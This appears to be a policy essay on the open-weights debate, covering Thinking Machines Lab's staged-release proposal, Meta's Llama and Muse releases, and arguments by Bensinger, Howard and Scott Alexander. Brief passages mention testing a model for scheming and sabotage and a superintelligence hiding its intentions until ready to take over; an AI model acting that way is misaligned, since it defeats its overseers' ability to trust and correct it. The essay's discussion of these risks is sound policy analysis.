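Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes the weights of its Inkling models, thinks developers can release powerful models safely if they do it in stages. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company accepts that release is irreversible and that publishing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. But it wants strong open models to exist, partly to keep expertise from being concentrated in a few laboratories.

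It asks whether the model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it. A developer might begin with monitored access on its own servers, then offer fine-tuning there or give access to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. Defenders would use the early stages to fix their software and develop better protections, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might become safe enough later. MIRI's test could allow for this, since the harm from a release depends partly on how well people can defend themselves, but MIRI did not discuss it.

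Thinking Machines Lab also compares new models with those already public. Before releasing Inkling, it ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The comparison is sensible because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But it lets the least careful developer set the standard. Once GLM-5.3 was public, another company could publish a model with similar hacking abilities and correctly say that it added little risk. Thinking Machines Lab partly anticipates this problem by saying that matching existing models is not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

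*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a think-tank report, similarly recommends that openness depend on demonstrated safety. But it notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A voluntary system of stages cannot prevent this. Such a system also has to work quickly, as Thinking Machines Lab recognises, because defenders may have only a few months before someone else publishes a comparable model.

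Staged release helps more against misuse than against misalignment. Defenders can repair software before attackers get a new tool, but it is much less clear how they could prepare for a system that plans better than they do. Thinking Machines Lab had outside testers look for scheming and sabotage in Inkling. It is also studying whether developers can remove specialised dangerous knowledge while preserving a model's general intelligence. If that worked, it could make open models much less useful for building weapons, but they would still have the general ability to plan and do science, which is Bensinger's main worry.

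## Meta's releases and the argument with defenders of open weights

Meta has been the best-known American publisher of open-weight models since 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been one of their most prominent defenders. Bensinger does not discuss Meta's releases or open-source AI in his recent comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so most of his answers to the defenders can only be inferred from his wider position. He mentions Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and argued publicly for openness, as an example of the "Full Takeover Skeptics", people who dismiss the idea that AI could take over. But he did so in an aside about how he had read someone's book review, not in reply to anything LeCun had said about open weights.

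### Meta's policy from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on the message board 4chan. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. OpenAI had once published its models too, but had decided this was "just not wise". Later that year, DailyAI reported that Holly Elmore, an activist who wants a pause in AI development, had led a protest outside Meta against what the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". Bensinger also worries about proliferation, but the campaign was Elmore's.

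When Meta released its largest Llama model in July 2024, it said that an open model had reached the frontier for the first time. Time contrasted Meta with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which kept their weights closed. Zuckerberg argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, he set out a plan for "personal superintelligence" and sounded more cautious, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. He cited the risk from superintelligence, which is also Bensinger's subject, but concluded only that Meta should choose its releases carefully, not that it should stop building such systems.

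In April 2026, Meta released the model Muse Spark without its weights. The blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026) noted that when a journalist asked about future open Llama models, Meta's spokesperson promised only that the current ones would stay available.

Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed its standard Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the old Llama licences. The model has 30 billion weights, and Meta designed it to run on a laptop, according to Fortune (2026). On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open-source AI. He promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them,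 according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Muse Glimmer is not a frontier model. The technology writer M.G. Siegler guessed that if Meta's next large model, codenamed Watermelon, matched the best in the world, Meta would keep its weights private and use it to train smaller open models. Google already does something similar with its closed Gemini and open Gemma models. If Siegler is right, Meta's policy on weights may end up close to what Bensinger asks for, since he called for closing the most advanced systems. But Meta would still be trying to build superintelligence, which is what he most wants to stop.

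By then open weights had broad support in the industry. Microsoft organised an open letter in their favour, dated 24 July 2026, whose signatories (235, according to Willison) included Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. When Scott Alexander looked for opponents of open weights in Astral Codex Ten that August, he found that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models, but they treated this as collateral damage. The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers fits this description fairly well, because it would prevent all new frontier models, open or closed, so it is not very surprising that Bensinger spends his time on the halt rather than on Meta.

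### Concentrated power

Zuckerberg argued in his 2026 essay that the biggest risk from AI is one entity getting too much control. LeCun had made a similar case while at Meta. According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he warned that regulating open AI research could leave a few companies in control of the industry, which he considered the most dangerous outcome imaginable.

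Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave a fuller version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He wrote that if governments restrict access to powerful models, some groups will still train their own or steal them through bribery or blackmail. Only those with enormous resources or few scruples would then have the most powerful technology, and they could become more powerful than any state. Howard pointed out that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation.

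Bensinger has discussed concentrated power, but in the hands of a government. In forum comments on Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build superintelligence first, he objected that a monopoly might not be possible. If superintelligence took less computing power to train than Aschenbrenner expected, the government could not keep it to itself or hold a long enough lead. The government would also have to solve a series of poorly understood technical problems within a few years, which he compared to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. He thinks a ban needs much less precision, because governments only have to lean hard towards "no" on a yes-or-no question.

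Howard's argument assumes that whoever has the most powerful AI can use it to dominate others. Going by what he has written, Bensinger would presumably reply that nobody can control a superintelligence, so publishing its weights would spread the danger without giving the public any power. This is a good answer if he is right about alignment, but it fails if developers learn to control such systems, because who has them would then matter enormously.

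His position is also less convincing for AI that falls short of superintelligence. A halt could leave companies in control of today's best closed models for decades. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, thinks they could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because a user can truly own an open model. Bensinger's argument doesn't require governments to protect the companies' advantage. Governments could allow the release of models too weak to be dangerous, but he has not proposed this.

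Bensinger has tried to correct the idea that a halt would take away ordinary people's computers. When someone described the proposal in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, the chips used to run AI, he called that a straw man. The book suggests that international monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. He quoted its online appendix, which prices one such chip at about $30,000 and describes it as designed for data centres. Someone running Muse Glimmer on a laptop would be far below that threshold.

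Bensinger considers the closed companies reckless, and a defender of open weights could also argue that free models take revenue from them. But competition might make those companies move faster, and he has complained about safety work that gives them cover for "increasing the heat and competitiveness of the field". It is unclear which effect is larger.

Zuckerberg also presented Meta's releases as an answer to Chinese open models, and asked the US government to support American ones. Bensinger rejected the idea of a race in his comments on Aschenbrenner. He thought the Chinese government had remarkably little interest in AGI, and would be more worried about being left behind or losing power than excited about winning. Chinese companies have since come within months of the frontier, so the commercial competition is real, but we can't infer from this how much their government wants superintelligence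 or whether it would agree to a ban.

### Outside research and defence

Open weights also let people outside the big companies study how models work. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls open weights key to progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A researcher with the weights can alter part of the network and see how the output changes, which an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot do. If enough people do this, today's crude methods might become reliable tools for finding faults.

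Bensinger wants some people to keep working on alignment, since nobody can rule out a series of breakthroughs. But he thinks alignment researchers have so far mainly shortened the time until AGI, partly by helping the field advance and partly by giving companies an excuse to compete harder. He doesn't want the research to reduce the chance of a halt, which he considers much more likely to succeed than alignment research.

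This suggests that he would not accept more research as a sufficient reason to publish weights. His concern is reasonable for frontier models, though he gives no examples in the comment. It is weaker for models already well behind the frontier, and there the defenders have the stronger argument. If governments halted frontier development for decades, those models would become more useful, because safety researchers would need existing systems to work on and open weights would let many more of them do so. MIRI has conceded this benefit.

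Defenders also argue that criminals will get powerful AI whatever the law says, so everyone else should be able to use it to protect themselves. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, although mostly favourable to openness, doubts that defence will keep up in the long term, because AI may lead to many new weapons of mass destruction and human bodies will remain vulnerable even if people protect their infrastructure. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca) that a model that helps researchers discover drugs might also help someone make a bioweapon more powerful than any before. He asked whether people really wanted such models to be open-source.

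Someone who fears only misuse can weigh the expected harms of a release against its benefits. If releasing a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year, which could be compared with the lives saved by new drugs and better defences. Such a critic might accept the release once vaccines improved or developers found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge. Neither change would satisfy Bensinger if the system could plan better than humans. He would also object to a company running such a system without releasing its weights, which a critic concerned only with misuse might allow.

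### The lag behind closed models

Alexander once opposed open AI himself. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), he argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI development goes. He imagined a careful scientist who works out how to build superintelligence and publishes the design, but waits to build it until the safety work is done. A careless rival downloads the design and runs it at once.

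In August 2026, he explained in Astral Codex Ten why he had become less worried. He had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. Training has turned out to require so much computing power that most people can use an open model but not improve on it. He estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the closed frontier. If the closed models are aligned, they will have those six months to warn people about the dangerous open ones and help them prepare. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

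Bensinger would almost certainly reject the condition that the closed models are aligned. If they are not, a closed company could cause the disaster before any open model caught up, and the lag would protect nobody. Alexander partly agrees, writing that nobody currently knows how to align AI and that the big companies do not have things under control. The lag should therefore reassure only people who expect those companies to solve alignment first. But this objection is not a special reason to restrict open weights, because it applies at least as strongly to the closed companies.

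Bensinger thinks three years is too short to solve alignment, so on his view six months would be very little time, even if a careful company built a dangerous system and decided not to run it. Alexander's point about computing power is stronger, but it will weaken as training gets cheaper, and a model that could do AI research would help its users build a better one.

Alexander expects smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before larger ones happen, and does not rely on the lag to prevent misuse. He thinks criminals will do billions of dollars of damage by hacking before they can destroy the internet, and that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. But he thinks campaigning against open weights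 now would use up political support and fail. He makes an exception for an AI takeover, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. Bensinger also thinks waiting for proof would be fatal in that case, so he could accept Alexander's advice on open weights and still demand an immediate halt.

A short lag is a problem for some kinds of pause. In a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book that Bensinger answered, the philosopher William MacAskill warned that stopping the leaders would let others catch up, leaving more groups in the race if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. A global halt would avoid this by stopping the developers of open models too, but the voluntary moratorium by leading companies that Bensinger supported in 2023 might not. If only the closed companies stopped today, within a few months anyone might be able to download models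 as good as theirs. Governments would have to act before then, or persuade the developers of open models to stop as well.
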